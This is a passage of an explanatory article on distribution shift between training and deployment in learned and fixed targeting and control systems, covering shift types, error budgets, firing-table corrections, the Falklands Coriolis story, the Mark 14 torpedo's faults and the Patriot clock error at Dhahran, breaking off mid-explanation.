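# Distribution shift between training and deployment in learned targeting and control systems

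## What distribution shift means for a system that aims or steers

A system that aims or steers turns measurements of the world into a physical action, such as the elevation of a gun barrel, the angle of a rudder or the pressure on a car's brakes. It does this using a model, which is a rule that takes inputs and gives outputs. Engineers derive the rule from physics, recorded data or both, and usually finish it before the system enters service. Distribution shift is a difference between the conditions they built or trained the model on and the conditions in which it operates.

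The vocabulary of distribution shift comes from machine learning. In the 2009 collection *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning*, Quiñonero-Candela, Sugiyama and colleagues point out that textbook methods assume the same distribution in training and in use, an assumption that probably any analysis of real-world data breaks to some degree. Their standard example is a spam filter that misses new kinds of spam. The same fault can make a gun miss its target or a vehicle collide with something.

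### From sensor to action

The chain has four links, each of which introduces assumptions: a sensor, a state estimate or classification, a computed output and an action. A state estimate gives figures for position, speed and attitude. A classification is a label, such as "pedestrian".

Suppose an underwater survey vehicle must stop short of a harbour wall. Its sonar times the echo of a pulse, and software converts the time t into a distance with d = ct/2, where c is the speed of sound in water. The designers fixed c at 1,500 metres per second, but the vehicle now works in near-freezing water, where sound travels at about 1,450. The computed distance to a wall 100 metres away is then about 103.4 metres. The error comes from c, not from the clock or the arithmetic. Here c is an assumed input, a quantity the model treats as known or constant. The braking calculation also assumes a mass for the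 vehicle, and the thruster command assumes that the thrusters deliver the commanded force.

When the middle link is a classification, the error can be all or nothing. Cummings (2026) found that possible false detections were by far the largest category of self-driving car crashes. In these crashes, the car brakes hard for an obstacle that does not exist, and the driver behind hits the car. Other vehicles rear-ended the self-driving car in 50% of crashes, compared with around 30% for human drivers. Nobody has established what causes the false detections, though Cummings mentions some evidence for shadows and suggests that a low sun may wash out the sensors. Such a crash can happen even when the brakes work as designed, because the error enters two links earlier.

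### Fixed models and the operating envelope

A fixed model is a rule from inputs to outputs that does not change during use. One example is a firing table, which gives gunners a barrel elevation for each range. Another is a neural network whose developers have frozen its weights, the numbers that training adjusted until the outputs matched a set of examples. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) limits its March 2024 guidance on machine learning to models "frozen" at the time of approval, excluding systems that keep learning in service.

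A firing table and a trained network each give the same output for the same input, even if conditions outside the input have changed. The table lists its standard conditions, so a gunner can compare them with the day's weather and apply a correction. The network's assumptions are implicit in its training data. The National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), written for the US Air Force, gives the example of a model whose training data include no below-freezing weather and which will therefore be inaccurate in the cold. The weights don't record that gap, so an engineer looking for it has to go back to the data, which may not include temperature records. EASA (2026), a paper for a conference of aviation authorities, makes the general point that a learned model's behaviour is inseparable from the data and learning process behind it.

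It is therefore important to write down an operating envelope, the range of conditions for which engineers designed and tested a system. EASA asks for an "operational domain", which describes the conditions for the whole system, and an "operational design domain", which refines them for the learned component in enough detail to guide the collection of training data and the monitoring of data in service. The limits may depend on one another. For example, an aircraft may tolerate less crosswind on a wet runway than on a dry one. In *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation*, Werner and Christensen (2026) criticize the lack of further guidance on how to define these domains and propose a tabular language for doing so. EASA published a proposed new issue of its guidance in June 2026, so the details may change.

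An operating envelope can also include conditions that the training data do not cover. If a training set contains cold days and warm nights but no cold nights, separate limits for temperature and light would still include cold nights.

### Covariate, prior and concept shift

Write x for the input to a model and y for the correct answer. The joint distribution p(x, y) describes how often each pairing of input and correct answer occurs, and it splits in two ways:

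p(x, y) = p(y | x) p(x) = p(x | y) p(y)

*A unifying view on dataset shift in classification* (Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues, 2012) defines dataset shift as any difference between training and use in p(x, y), the joint probability of an input and its answer. It names the main kinds of shift by the factor that changes, such as p(y | x), the probability of an answer given the input, or p(x | y), the probability of an input given the answer.

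In covariate shift, p(x) changes and p(y | x) stays the same. Suppose a lane-keeping system has to choose a steering-wheel angle from the curvature of the road and the speed of the car. Its developers train it on motorways, and a customer drives it into the mountains. The right angle for a given bend at a given speed has not changed, but tight bends have become common. Amos Storkey points out in the opening chapter of the collection by Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues that such a change makes no difference to a model that has p(y | x) right, since a correct rule stays correct however often each input occurs. But most learned models are approximations that fit best where the training data were dense. A network that fits gentle bends closely and tight ones badly will score well on motorway data, where tight bends are rare, but will often be wrong in the mountains.

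Prior shift leaves p(x | y) alone and changes p(y), the frequency of each class. Imagine a camera that sorts flying objects into drones and birds so that a tracking mount can follow the drones. It flags 95% of drones and, wrongly, 5% of birds. On a test set with equal numbers of each, 95 alarms in every 100 are real. At an airfield where one object in a hundred is a drone, 10,000 objects produce 95 real alarms and 495 false ones, so about 16 in 100 are real. Neither the drones nor the birds look any different from before. The best cut-off between the classes has moved as well: as one class becomes rarer, a classifier should demand stronger evidence for it, and a fixed classifier keeps the old cut-off. (The closing summary of Moreno-Torres and colleagues describes prior shift with p(y | x) constant. This contradicts their own definition, because by Bayes' rule a change in p(y) alone generally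 changes p(y | x) too.)

In concept shift, the correct answer for the same input changes. A ship's autopilot, for example, sets the rudder angle from the heading error and rate of turn. If engineers tuned it on an empty ship, the same heading error needs a different rudder angle once the ship is loaded. Moreno-Torres and colleagues call this the hardest of the shifts that researchers had tackled. *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025), a study of software that tracks what students know, agrees because concept shift changes p(y | x), the distribution of answers for a given input, which is what a supervised model tries to estimate.

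Whether a change counts as covariate or concept shift depends on what the model measures. If the autopilot has a load sensor, a heavy cargo is an unusual input, but the correct response to that input hasn't changed, so this is covariate shift. Without the sensor, load is a hidden variable and its effects appear as concept shift. The same thing happens in *The Distribution Shift Problem in Transportation Networks using Reinforcement Learning and AI* (2025), where a traffic-signal controller receives the number of vehicles in each lane. After the traffic pattern changes, the same count can be followed by quite different traffic over the next few minutes. Most incorrect assumed inputs have this effect. For example, the same sonar echo time corresponds to different distances in warm and cold water.

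A change in how a sensor measures the world causes a type of distribution shift that Storkey calls domain shift. The correct answer depends on a true quantity x₀, but the model receives only x = f(x₀), where f is the measuring process. When a camera moves from a well-lit area to a dark one, f changes, although the scene may contain the same objects.

Real deployments rarely change only one factor. A vehicle classifier that goes from a desert test range to a northern winter meets new backgrounds and a new mix of vehicles at the same time. In 2012, Moreno-Torres and colleagues left such combinations out of their analysis because they considered them uncommon and, at the time, impossible to solve. The claim that they are uncommon looks doubtful for equipment that moves between regions. *Factorizable joint shift revisited* (2026) notes criticism that assuming only covariate shift or only prior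 shift is too narrow for common tasks, and analyses a type of shift that combines the two.

### How the conditions come to differ

Sometimes the training data were unrepresentative from the start, and conditions have not changed since. If crews cancel test flights in storms, the recorded data contain no storms. Statisticians call this sample selection bias. Storkey adds that sensors can also cause it if they fail most often in the conditions that would have produced extreme readings.

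Some shifts are sudden, such as when a unit moves to another region or a workshop fits a replacement camera. The National Academies give the example of a sensor software update that alters the data reaching the model. Gradual shift, or drift, builds up during use as dirt collects on a lens or the landscape in satellite images changes. Drift is hard to notice because each day's data look much like the previous day's, and only a comparison with the original training data would show how far they have moved.

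Moreno-Torres and colleagues observe that an opponent who works around a classifier can introduce any kind of distribution shift, and the National Academies add that the opponent may be able to do so by altering the environment, without access to the computer. A test score of 98% is therefore a less reliable guide to performance against an opponent, because it is an average over the test set and the opponent has every reason to supply inputs like the 2% the system got wrong. Conflict also makes it harder to collect the data that autonomous systems need, according to UNIDIR, the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, which warns that these systems may not always perform exactly as they did in testing.

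### Feedback, bias and random error

The effect of a wrong model depends on whether the system checks its results. An open-loop system computes an action once, such as the aim for an unguided shell, and does not measure the outcome. A closed-loop system measures the outcome, compares it with the goal and acts again.

Suppose a motor must turn a camera mount through 50 degrees, but cold grease makes it turn only 90% as far as the controller's model predicts. In open loop, the mount stops at 45 degrees. In closed loop, the controller measures the remaining 5 degrees and commands another move, which leaves 0.5 degrees, then 0.05 after the next. If r is the ratio of actual to predicted response, the error after n moves is (1 − r)ⁿ times the original error. Feedback can therefore compensate for a large error in the motor model, but if r exceeds 2, each move overshoots by more than the previous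 error and the mount swings more and more widely.

Feedback does not correct a wrong measurement. If the angle sensor reads 2 degrees high, the loop settles when the sensor reads 50 degrees, which leaves the mount at 48.

That offset is a bias error, which repeats in the same direction and so does not average out as random error does. For the average of n independent readings, each with bias b and random spread σ, the mean squared error is b² + σ²/n. If the sonar vehicle hovers 100 metres from the wall, with a bias of 3.4 metres and a random spread of 5 metres, one reading has a typical error of about 6 metres. Averaging a hundred readings reduces that to about 3.44 metres, and more readings cannot bring it below 3.4. The average also becomes steadier as readings are added, which an operator could easily mistake for accuracy.

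Distribution shift can add random error, as fog does to a camera image. The bigger problem is bias, which arises because the same wrong assumption goes into every calculation.

### Confidence and accuracy

Many classifiers give each label a score between 0 and 1, which people read as confidence. Accuracy is the share of labels that are correct, and measuring it requires comparing the labels with the truth. Developers can calibrate the scores on test data so that labels scored 0.9 are correct nine times in ten. This match holds for data like the test data, but a distribution shift can change the accuracy while the scores stay the same.

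A classifier can remain confident after a shift has made it wrong. In an example from Moreno-Torres and colleagues, training inputs cluster around −2 and 2, and the probability of class 1 is 1/(1 + exp(−x/0.2)). At x = −1 the formula gives 0.007, so a classifier that has learned it chooses class 0 with 99.3% confidence. If a concept shift then makes class 1 the correct answer for inputs near −1, the classifier's confidence at x = −1 is still 99.3%, but it is wrong nearly every time for inputs in that region. At x = 10, far from any training example, the formula gives a probability of class 1 that rounds to 1, because confidence grows with distance from the boundary between the classes, regardless of how much training data lay nearby.

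Larger networks are more complicated than this curve, but the National Academies describe the same weakness in them: AI models cannot robustly detect when an input lies outside their training distribution, and a little extra sensor noise, invisible to the eye, can cause errors. Some designs let a system act only when its score passes a threshold, but both of the labels above would have passed a threshold of 0.95.

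## How a wrong assumption becomes a miss

The underwater vehicle overestimated its distance from the harbour wall by 3.4% because its designers had set the speed of sound 3.4% too high. Few input errors produce an output error of the same percentage, as this one did. Some grow and others almost vanish, and an error in the same input can do either, depending on operating conditions.

### Sensitivity to one input

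If a system computes an output y = f(x), a small input error dx changes the output by about f′(x)dx. Engineers call the derivative f′(x) a sensitivity coefficient. The University of Reading's *Introduction to sensitivity coefficients* gives mathematical, numerical and experimental methods for finding one, all equally valid. An engineer can differentiate the formula, change the input slightly in a computer model, or change it in a physical trial and measure the result.

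The textbook example is a projectile that takes off at speed v and angle θ, meets no air resistance and lands at the height it started from. Its range is

R = v² sin(2θ)/g

where g is the acceleration due to gravity. Because the formula squares v, a 1% error in launch speed gives about a 2% error in range, or 400 metres at 20 kilometres. An error in g counts only once. Gravity is about 0.5% stronger at the poles than at the equator, so a value of g that is right for one gives a range about 100 metres out at the other.

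The sensitivity of range to launch angle is dR/dθ = 2v² cos(2θ)/g, which depends on the angle itself. If the launch speed gives a maximum range of 20 kilometres, a projectile launched at 15 degrees travels 10 kilometres, and an error of one degree moves the landing point by about 600 metres. At 45 degrees, cos(2θ) is zero and the same error moves it only 12 metres, because the curve of range against angle is flat at its peak. *The Production of Firing Tables for Cannon Artillery* (Dickinson, 1967) also puts the maximum range of real guns near 45 degrees.

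Unlike the angle error, the speed error has a larger effect at 45 degrees, where an extra 1% of speed adds 400 metres, than at 15 degrees, where it adds 200. An engineer who tested only at 45 degrees would conclude that speed matters and that a cheap angle sensor is good enough. If users then worked mostly at 15 degrees, the angle sensor could become the main source of error even though it was no less accurate than before. The lane-keeping system that was trained on motorways and then used on mountain bends had the same problem.

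### Error budgets

When several inputs are wrong, their effects add up:

dy ≈ (∂f/∂x₁)dx₁ + (∂f/∂x₂)dx₂ + …

Each partial derivative is the sensitivity to one input while the others stay fixed. An error budget lists these contributions so engineers can see which ones matter.

The total error depends on whether the individual errors are random or biased. If errors of 100, 30 and 20 metres are random and independent, they partly cancel, and the typical total is their sum in quadrature, √(100² + 30² + 20²), or about 106 metres. If they are biases in the same direction, the total is 150 metres every time.

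Quadrature makes small random errors almost irrelevant. In this example, removing the 20-metre error only reduces the total to 104 metres, while halving the 100-metre error reduces it to 62. Biases can behave differently because they have signs and can partly cancel. If the three contributions are +100, −30 and −20 metres, the total is 50 metres. Correcting the −30-metre bias fixes a real fault but raises the total to 80 metres.

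Dickinson, who worked at the US Army's Ballistic Research Laboratories, used quadrature to describe how shells scatter in range:

E_R² = (E_v ∂R/∂v)² + (E_θ ∂R/∂θ)² + (E_C ∂R/∂C)²

Each E is a probable error, the distance from the average within which half the results fall. C is the ballistic coefficient, which describes how well a shell keeps its speed in air. The laboratory measured the scatter in range and speed, then worked out the other two terms from what remained. The error budget was built from groups of ten shots and had errors of its own. Sometimes the speed term alone came out larger than the whole measured scatter, and the laboratory set the negative remainder to zero.

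A bias of unknown size is harder to account for. A worked example in ISO's international guide to measurement uncertainty uses an instrument with separate certified figures for random and systematic error, and adds the two in quadrature. This is a reasonable way to state the uncertainty of one result, because the direction of the systematic error is unknown. It is less suitable for a long series of results, because the instrument's systematic error is the same in each one.

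Distribution shift also undermines the assumption that errors are independent. Cold weather makes air denser, which slows a shell down, and it makes propellant burn more slowly, which reduces the launch speed. If each effect shortens the range by 100 metres, adding them in quadrature, as if they were independent, gives 141 metres, but the shell lands 200 metres short. An error budget that was accurate for the small, unrelated errors of an ordinary day can therefore be too optimistic when one cause changes several inputs together.

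### How firing tables correct for conditions

Firing tables list these sensitivities. According to Dickinson, the standard conditions used in the tables are arbitrary. For example, the standard propellant temperature is 70 degrees Fahrenheit (21 degrees Celsius).

No trial takes place in exactly standard conditions, so the laboratory had to correct for the differences. For each propellant charge of a typical howitzer, crews fired 120 rounds in groups of ten. Balloons recorded the wind, temperature and air density aloft, and a pair of coils near the muzzle timed each shell to give its speed. A computer then calculated the flight using the measured weather and speed, compared the calculated range with the real one and adjusted the ballistic coefficient until they matched. It could then use that coefficient to calculate the range in standard conditions.

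The US Navy used a similar method. According to *USN Range Tables*, its proving ground fired four to seven shots at each of a series of elevations, then fired at 15 degrees again. This would help show whether anything had changed during the trial.

Gunners use the table's correction columns to adjust for non-standard conditions. The main ones in Dickinson cover launch speed, wind along the line of fire, air temperature, air density and projectile weight. To fill in the density column, for instance, the computer changed the density by 10%, left everything else standard and divided the change in range by ten. This gave the correction for 1%, a numerical estimate of the partial derivative ∂R/∂ρ, where R is range and ρ is air density. The laboratory had to find by experiment how propellant temperature and projectile weight affected launch speed. Crews alternated rounds at the standard temperature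 with warmer or colder ones, and lighter projectiles with heavier ones, so that a slow change in the wind or the barrel would affect both kinds about equally.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a target is 10,000 metres away, there is a headwind of 10 knots, and the air is 2% denser than standard. The table gives a correction of 12 metres for each knot of headwind and 40 metres for each 1% of extra density, so the corrections are 120 and 80 metres. The gunner looks up the elevation for 10,200 metres, and the wind and the dense air bring the shell down at 10,000. Dickinson calls the 10,200 metres a hypothetical range.

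The inputs to this sum are simplified. A shell may pass through layers of air with different winds, but the table takes a single figure. Meteorologists therefore supplied a "ballistic wind", the constant wind that would have the same overall effect as the real ones. Each weather message applied to a stated area and period, which was two hours in Dickinson's example. Corrections made from the message after that period used outdated weather data, even if they were calculated correctly.

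The laboratory also simplified the shell's flight. A howitzer table required about 200,000 calculated trajectories, which would have taken about 10,000 hours of computer time with the full equations for a spinning shell. Treating the shell as a point cut this to about 20 hours. The simpler model reproduced where shells landed but not their exact paths, and its flight times were too short. The fitted ballistic coefficient compensated for some of the model's faults, but only in range. Uses that depended on flight time, such as setting a time fuze, required another fitted correction.

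How well all this worked depended on the table. Aubin's account of French mathematicians who worked on ballistics in the First World War describes gunners at the front who were bitter about their inadequate tables. Half a century later, Dickinson wrote that a first-round hit was still the ideal but seldom happened except by coincidence. With an observer to report where shells fell, gunners could expect to hit with the third or fourth round.

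### Where linear correction fails

A correction column multiplies a departure from standard by a fixed slope. The true relationship is usually a curve, so the correction is accurate only near the point where the slope was measured. In the vacuum formula, each extra 1% of speed adds about 2% to the range, so a fixed slope predicts that 20% more speed will add 40%. The formula itself gives 44%, a difference of 800 metres at a standard range of 20 kilometres.

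Firing tables partly account for this curvature with separate columns for increases and decreases in each input. In the vacuum formula, 10% more speed adds 21% to the range, while 10% less removes only 19%, so a single slope cannot match both.

Curvature can also turn random error into bias. At 45 degrees, an angle error in either direction makes the projectile fall short, since no other angle reaches as far. If the angle varies at random with a standard deviation of one degree, the average range drops by about 12 metres, although the average angle is exactly right. A draft amendment from the Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology, JCGM's *Evaluation of measurement data* (2025), tells users to add a term for this when the curvature is significant:

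½ Σ (∂²f/∂xᵢ²) u²(xᵢ)

Here u(xᵢ) is the standard uncertainty of input i. The same applies to the spread. The international guide recommends a first-order approximation and suggests a second-order one where the first is inadequate, as Wang and Iyer (2005) explain in *On Higher Order Corrections for Propagating Uncertainties*. They derived the formulas and wrote a program to apply them. Before computers, gunnery mathematicians extended their approximations by hand. In *A Ballistic Paradox*, the mathematician J. E. Littlewood recalls that formulas derived for small values of a parameter, some carried to the fourth or fifth order, proved surprisingly accurate in the First World War.

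Interacting inputs cause a different error. The laboratory calculated each correction with every other input at its standard value, but the effect of one departure can depend on another. The earlier projectile, fired at 15 degrees, has a range of 10 kilometres. Raising the speed by 10% adds 2,100 metres, and raising the angle by one degree adds 598. The two corrections together predict an increase of 2,698 metres, but making both changes adds 2,824. The corrections miss 126 metres because the extra degree adds more range at the higher speed. An engineer could add a column for each pair of inputs, but ten inputs would require 45 more columns.

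A missing input is the hardest failure to notice, because a sensitivity analysis can rank only the inputs it includes. The vacuum formula has no term for air, so differentiating it cannot show that air density matters, and an error budget based on it would give air a contribution of zero. For a fast shell, however, leaving out air is the formula's largest error.

Leaving something out can also be a sensible decision. Dickinson explains that field gunners ignored "jump", the small change in a barrel's angle caused by the shock of firing, because it contributed little to the scatter. The printed tables corrected for the Earth's rotation, but the slide rules and cards that gunners used for speed did not. US Navy range tables assumed a flat plane between gun and target. Over 20 kilometres the sea curves about 31 metres below that plane, so a shell descending at 45 degrees would travel about 31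 metres further than predicted. The Bureau of Ordnance's *Range Ballistic Corrections due to curvature and rotation of the earth* (1943) set out how to apply these "small corrections", after questions about the proper method.

Linear methods also need an output that changes smoothly. A classifier's label stays the same for most small changes in its input, then flips at the boundary between two classes. The label's sensitivity coefficient is therefore zero almost everywhere, however close the input is to the boundary. In systems that keep running, a constant input error can produce an output error that grows with time, so one coefficient is not enough to describe it.

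### The Falkland Islands story

In December 1914, a British squadron sank most of a German squadron near the Falkland Islands. According to a story in several physics textbooks, the British shells kept landing 100 yards to the left of their targets because the designers of the gunsights had corrected for the Earth's rotation at 50 degrees north, and the battle took place at about 50 degrees south.

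In the northern hemisphere, the Earth's rotation makes a shell drift to the right of its line of fire, so a sight that corrects for this aims slightly left. In the southern hemisphere the shell drifts left, and the northern correction adds to the drift, making the miss twice as large as with no correction. A sight set for northern latitudes would therefore bias every salvo fired in the south.

Graney (2022), in *Wide of the mark by 100 yards*, concludes that the story is a myth. The earliest version he found is in Littlewood's *A Mathematician's Miscellany* (1953), which credits "an officer who was there". Littlewood seemed to express some doubt about the story, but later authors left that out. It spread through textbooks and teaching material, including Birse's *Hint 5* (2000), written for physics students. Graney himself repeated it in a 2015 book.

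Graney calculated a drift of about 50 yards, or 100 when doubled, so the figure in the story was at least plausible. His case against the story rests mainly on Spencer-Cooper's *The Battle of the Falkland Islands, Before and After* (1919), which officers from the battle had checked and which mentions no such problem with the sights. The book also reports that German salvoes had a spread of about 200 yards, and Graney argues that an error of even 100 yards would not have been a major issue by comparison. He also argues that the British would have discovered any problem with the sights a month earlier, when they fought the Germans off Coronel in Chile, also in the southern hemisphere.

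The Coronel argument is weaker than it looks. Graney acknowledges in his longer account for the Vatican Observatory that the drift would have been somewhat smaller at Coronel, though not dramatically. Poor visibility is a bigger problem for the argument. Spencer-Cooper writes that in the fading light the British could not see where their shells fell and at times fired at the flashes of the German guns. They could hardly have noticed a consistent error to the left under those conditions. Two of the British ships also went down with everyone aboard, so no one from them could have reported one.

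The comparison with the 200-yard spread is also flawed, because the figure describes German salvoes, not British ones, and Spencer-Cooper doesn't give its direction. Shells from a salvo usually scatter more along the line of fire than across it, whereas the drift is sideways. The main German ships were roughly 160 yards long. If one was side-on and the British aimed at its middle, a sideways shift of 100 yards would put the centre of the salvo past the end of the ship.

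However, 100 yards is probably too high. For a fairly flat trajectory, the sideways drift is about ΩXT sin L, where Ω is the Earth's rate of rotation (0.0000729 radians per second), X the range, T the flight time and L the latitude. At 15,000 yards and 52.5 degrees south, a 30-second flight gives a drift of 26 yards. A 50-yard drift would require a flight of almost a minute, which is unlikely for naval guns firing at low elevation. Correcting in the wrong direction would double the 26-yard drift to a miss of about 52 yards, and the centre of the salvo would still fall on the ship.

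Graney is probably right, mainly because the story depends on one second-hand account published 39 years after the battle. Some shells may well have fallen to the left. But Spencer-Cooper describes long ranges, smoke across the guns and trouble seeing well enough to correct the sights. Any of these could have hidden a 50-yard error or caused a larger one.

How much such an error matters depends on the scatter around it. The two combine as they did for a single sonar reading. If the random spread is 200 yards, a bias of 50 yards raises the typical miss from 200 to 206 yards, a difference too small to notice in battle. If better guns and rangefinders cut the spread to 25 yards, the same bias raises the typical miss from 25 to 56 yards. A wrong assumption that was harmless in an inaccurate system can therefore become the main source of error once engineers have reduced the others.

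## Weapons used outside the conditions they were designed for

The Mark 14, the US Navy's main submarine torpedo in the Second World War, had three serious faults, and fixing each one exposed the next. The faults remained until the war because the Navy had tested the torpedo under different conditions from those in which submarines fired it. The Patriot air defence system later failed for similar reasons. In 1991 a Patriot battery ran for much longer than its designers had expected, and in 2003 the system's software for recognising missiles was operating among many friendly aircraft.

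### The Mark 6 exploder

An exploder sets off a torpedo's warhead. Early exploders went off on contact with the side of a ship, where warships carried most of their armour. In 1922 the Bureau of Ordnance, which was responsible for the US Navy's weapons, told its torpedo station at Newport, Rhode Island, to develop a better one. The station produced the Mark 6, which was meant to set off the warhead a few feet beneath the hull and break the ship's keel.

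A steel ship distorts the Earth's magnetic field, and as the torpedo passed through the distortion, the changing field altered the voltage in a coil, Smithsonian curator Frank Blazich writes in an article for the U.S. Naval Institute. A large enough change released a spring that drove two firing pins into a detonating cap. If the torpedo hit the ship instead, the impact released the same pins.

The signal depended on the direction of the Earth's magnetic field, which changes with latitude. According to F. J. Milford's history of US torpedoes for the Naval Submarine League, the field is horizontal at the magnetic equator, vertical at the magnetic poles and inclined at about 60 degrees at Newport. The Mark 6 responded to changes in the horizontal part of the field. In the simplest model, which treats the ship as a small magnet aligned with the Earth's field, the rate of change directly beneath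 the ship is proportional to the vertical part of the Earth's field, so it is zero at the magnetic equator, where the fastest changes are off to either side. Real ships are more complicated, partly because their hulls have permanent magnetism, but Milford describes the same pattern. In the tropical Pacific, the Mark 6 could therefore receive a weaker signal than at Newport, or receive it at the wrong moment.

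The exploder had no input for the inclination of the field, so the same voltage corresponded to different positions relative to the ship at Newport and near the equator. This was a concept shift caused by a hidden variable.

The Navy's live tests could not have revealed this. They consisted of two torpedoes fired at an old submarine, L-8, off Newport on 26 May 1926. The first passed underneath without exploding, and the second broke the submarine in two. With one success in two shots, the 95% confidence interval for the true success rate runs from about 1% to 99%. Both torpedoes were also Mark 10s, which travelled at 36 knots, ten knots slower than the Mark 14.

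*Mark XIV Torpedo Case Study* (Matthews, 2011) describes a secret attempt in the early 1930s to measure the magnetic field of the cruiser Indianapolis at the equator, so someone in the Navy evidently suspected that latitude mattered. But according to the Naval Submarine League's *A New Perspective*, the exploder's only live tests before the war were the two shots in 1926.

### Errors in depth and impact

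The Mark 14 controlled its depth by measuring water pressure. Water flowing past a torpedo changes the pressure on its skin, and the effect rises with the square of the speed. Milford calculates that at 45 knots the pressure on the nose is too high by the equivalent of 88 feet of seawater. The Mark 14's sensor was near the tail, where the pressure is too low, so the rudders took the torpedo deeper until the reading matched the setting. A shortfall one-tenth the size of the error at the nose would make a torpedo run almost 9 feet too deep.

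Newport checked the torpedo's depth with a recorder that, like the torpedo's depth control, measured pressure at a point where the flow lowered it. The error was almost the same in both instruments, so their readings agreed but were wrong. Engineers who checked the recorder in a tank of still water would find no error, because it appeared only in moving water.

Newport occasionally fired torpedoes through a net, where the hole gave an independent measurement of how deep the torpedo had run. But *Torpedoes*, a chapter in the Bureau's own history of the war, explains that nets hang crookedly in a current, so when the nets and the recorder gave different depths, Newport discounted the nets.

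The practice torpedoes also differed from the real ones. Newport fitted them with heads that made them float after a run so that crews could recover them. The Bureau increased the explosive charge from 507 to 668 pounds, and the practice heads no longer matched the weight of the warheads. In fleet exercises, crews set torpedoes to pass under the target ship to avoid damaging it, and nobody measured how far under they went.

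The contact mechanism had a separate problem. The Navy had used it successfully in a torpedo that travelled at 33.5 knots, but the Mark 14 travelled at 46.3 knots, which almost doubled the forces in a square hit. These forces bent the pins that guided the firing mechanism, so it sometimes missed the detonating cap. The exploder was more likely to work after a glancing hit, which exerted less force.

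### How the faults hid one another

To sink a ship by contact, a torpedo had to run shallow enough to strike the hull, reach it without exploding early and then detonate. If each step succeeded 30% of the time (an invented figure), only 2.7% of shots would work. An engineer who completely repaired the firing mechanism would raise that to 9%, but would still have about a 15% chance of seeing 20 failures in a row, and could easily conclude that the repair had not helped.

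The faults also masked one another. While torpedoes ran too deep, few struck a hull, so crews had few chances to notice that the contact mechanism was faulty. Deep running could also explain the magnetic exploder's failures, because a ship's magnetic disturbance weakens with distance. After crews corrected the depth, they got more hits and discovered that a hit did not always cause an explosion.

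Testing one component at a time is unreliable if the test still uses the rest of a faulty system. Each of the Mark 14 torpedo's faults needed a test that isolated it, such as firing through a net to measure depth or at a solid target to check the contact mechanism.

### Why the Bureau disbelieved field reports

Submarine captains reported misses, early explosions and duds from the first months of the war. The Bureau had some reason to doubt them. Its records showed torpedoes running at the correct depth, and captains could not see how deep their torpedoes had run. A miss could also result from bad aim or poor maintenance. Some torpedoes did work. Milford thinks the magnetic exploder accounted for some, perhaps a large fraction, of the 1.4 million tons of Japanese merchant shipping that submarines sank by August 1943.

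The reports from the fleet also contradicted one another. *Torpedoes* mentions this as a reason for the Bureau's confidence, but the Bureau should have treated it as a clue, because faults that depend on latitude, speed and angle of impact will produce inconsistent reports from crews who are all telling the truth.

The Bureau had missed a clearer warning in 1938. During an exercise off Coronado, California, half of a destroyer group's torpedoes failed, and many surfaced with mud on their heads even though the water was 90 feet deep. The mud provided a measurement of depth that did not depend on the recorder. The officer the Bureau sent to investigate gave more weight to signs of bad maintenance and rough handling.

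In December 1941, Jacobs, the captain of the submarine Sargo, had the magnetic part of his torpedo exploders disconnected on the boat's first war patrol. He got into considerable trouble for it, but disconnecting the magnetic part became official policy 18 months later.

*Torpedoes* attributes the Bureau's reluctance to misplaced confidence in its own work, not to a cover-up. Milford's account is harsher. Newport had held a monopoly on torpedo development since 1923, had little contact with outside engineers and kept the exploder so secret that some of its users did not fully understand it. A torpedo cost about $10,000 during the Depression, roughly as much as a fighter aircraft without its engine, which discouraged destroying one in a test. This cost explains the lack of live tests before the war better than the delay once the war began, when submarines were already firing the torpedoes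 at ships and Newport could have hung a net to test them.

### How the Navy corrected the torpedo

Newport's tests in October 1941 suggested that the Mark 14 torpedo ran 4 feet too deep, but nobody told the submarine commands. In June 1942 Charles Lockwood, the admiral in charge of submarines in the Southwest Pacific, had torpedoes fired through a fishing net in Australia, and the holes were about 11 feet too low. The Bureau of Ordnance objected to his method. After the head of the Navy intervened, the Bureau ran new tests and on 1 August confirmed an error of 10 feet.

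The error was consistent, so crews could then compensate by setting each torpedo 10 feet shallower, even without knowing the cause. A later modification moved the pressure opening into the flooded middle of the torpedo, away from the flow.

The Bureau issued complicated instructions for using the magnetic exploder at different latitudes. This was reasonable, much like the correction columns in a firing table, but captains had to select the right conditions during an attack. The German navy had tried an adjustable exploder and given up. On 24 June 1943 Admiral Nimitz ordered the Pacific Fleet to disconnect the magnetic feature. Submarines in the Southwest Pacific, under a different command, kept it until December 1943 according to Milford, or March 1944 according to another article for the Naval Submarine League.

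The remaining fault was in the contact mechanism. The submarine Tinosa fired eight torpedoes squarely at a stationary tanker from 850 yards, and they failed to explode. Lockwood, who by then commanded the Pacific Fleet's submarines, had two torpedoes fired at underwater cliffs in Hawaii, and one was a dud. His staff then dropped ten dummy warheads with real exploders onto a steel plate from 90 feet, and seven failed. An object falling from that height lands at about 45 knots, so the test reproduced the torpedo's speed without a ship or water. Lighter firing-pin parts reduced the force on the guides, and by mid-October 1943 all submarines leaving Pearl Harbor carried them.

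*A New Perspective* cites manuals from 1944 and 1945 to argue that this history treats the Bureau unfairly, because later exploders solved the latitude problem. The manuals are good evidence that the magnetic principle was workable and that the Bureau kept improving it, but that does not excuse the first two years of the war, when the fleet had to find the faults in combat.

### Patriot at Dhahran, 1991

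On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud missile hit a US Army barracks in Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 soldiers. A Patriot battery was protecting the nearby air base but did not fire. *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a report to Congress from the US General Accounting Office, attributes the failure to an error in how the battery's computer handled time.

Patriot's designers built it to defend Europe against Soviet aircraft and cruise missiles flying at up to about Mach 2, or 1,500 miles per hour. They expected a battery to stay in one place for only a few hours, to avoid detection. In the Gulf War, batteries generally stayed in permanent positions and faced Scuds flying at about Mach 5, or 3,750 miles per hour. The battery at Dhahran ran for more than 100 hours.

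After the Patriot's radar detected a possible Scud, the computer predicted where it would appear next. The computer then processed only the radar signals from the range gate, an area around that point. If it found an object there, it treated the object as a confirmed Scud. If the prediction was too far off, the missile would be outside the gate and the system would stop tracking it.

The computer's clock counted tenths of a second as a whole number. To get seconds, the software multiplied the count by 0.1, a number that has no exact binary form, just as one third has no exact decimal form. The computer stored numbers in 24 bits. Skeel, in *Roundoff Error and the Patriot Missile* (1992), showed that the errors match a value of 0.1 cut off after 23 binary digits. Multiplying 0.1 by 2²³ gives 838,860.8, and dropping the fraction leaves 838,860. The stored value is therefore too small by 0.8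 × 2⁻²³. As a proportion of 0.1, this is

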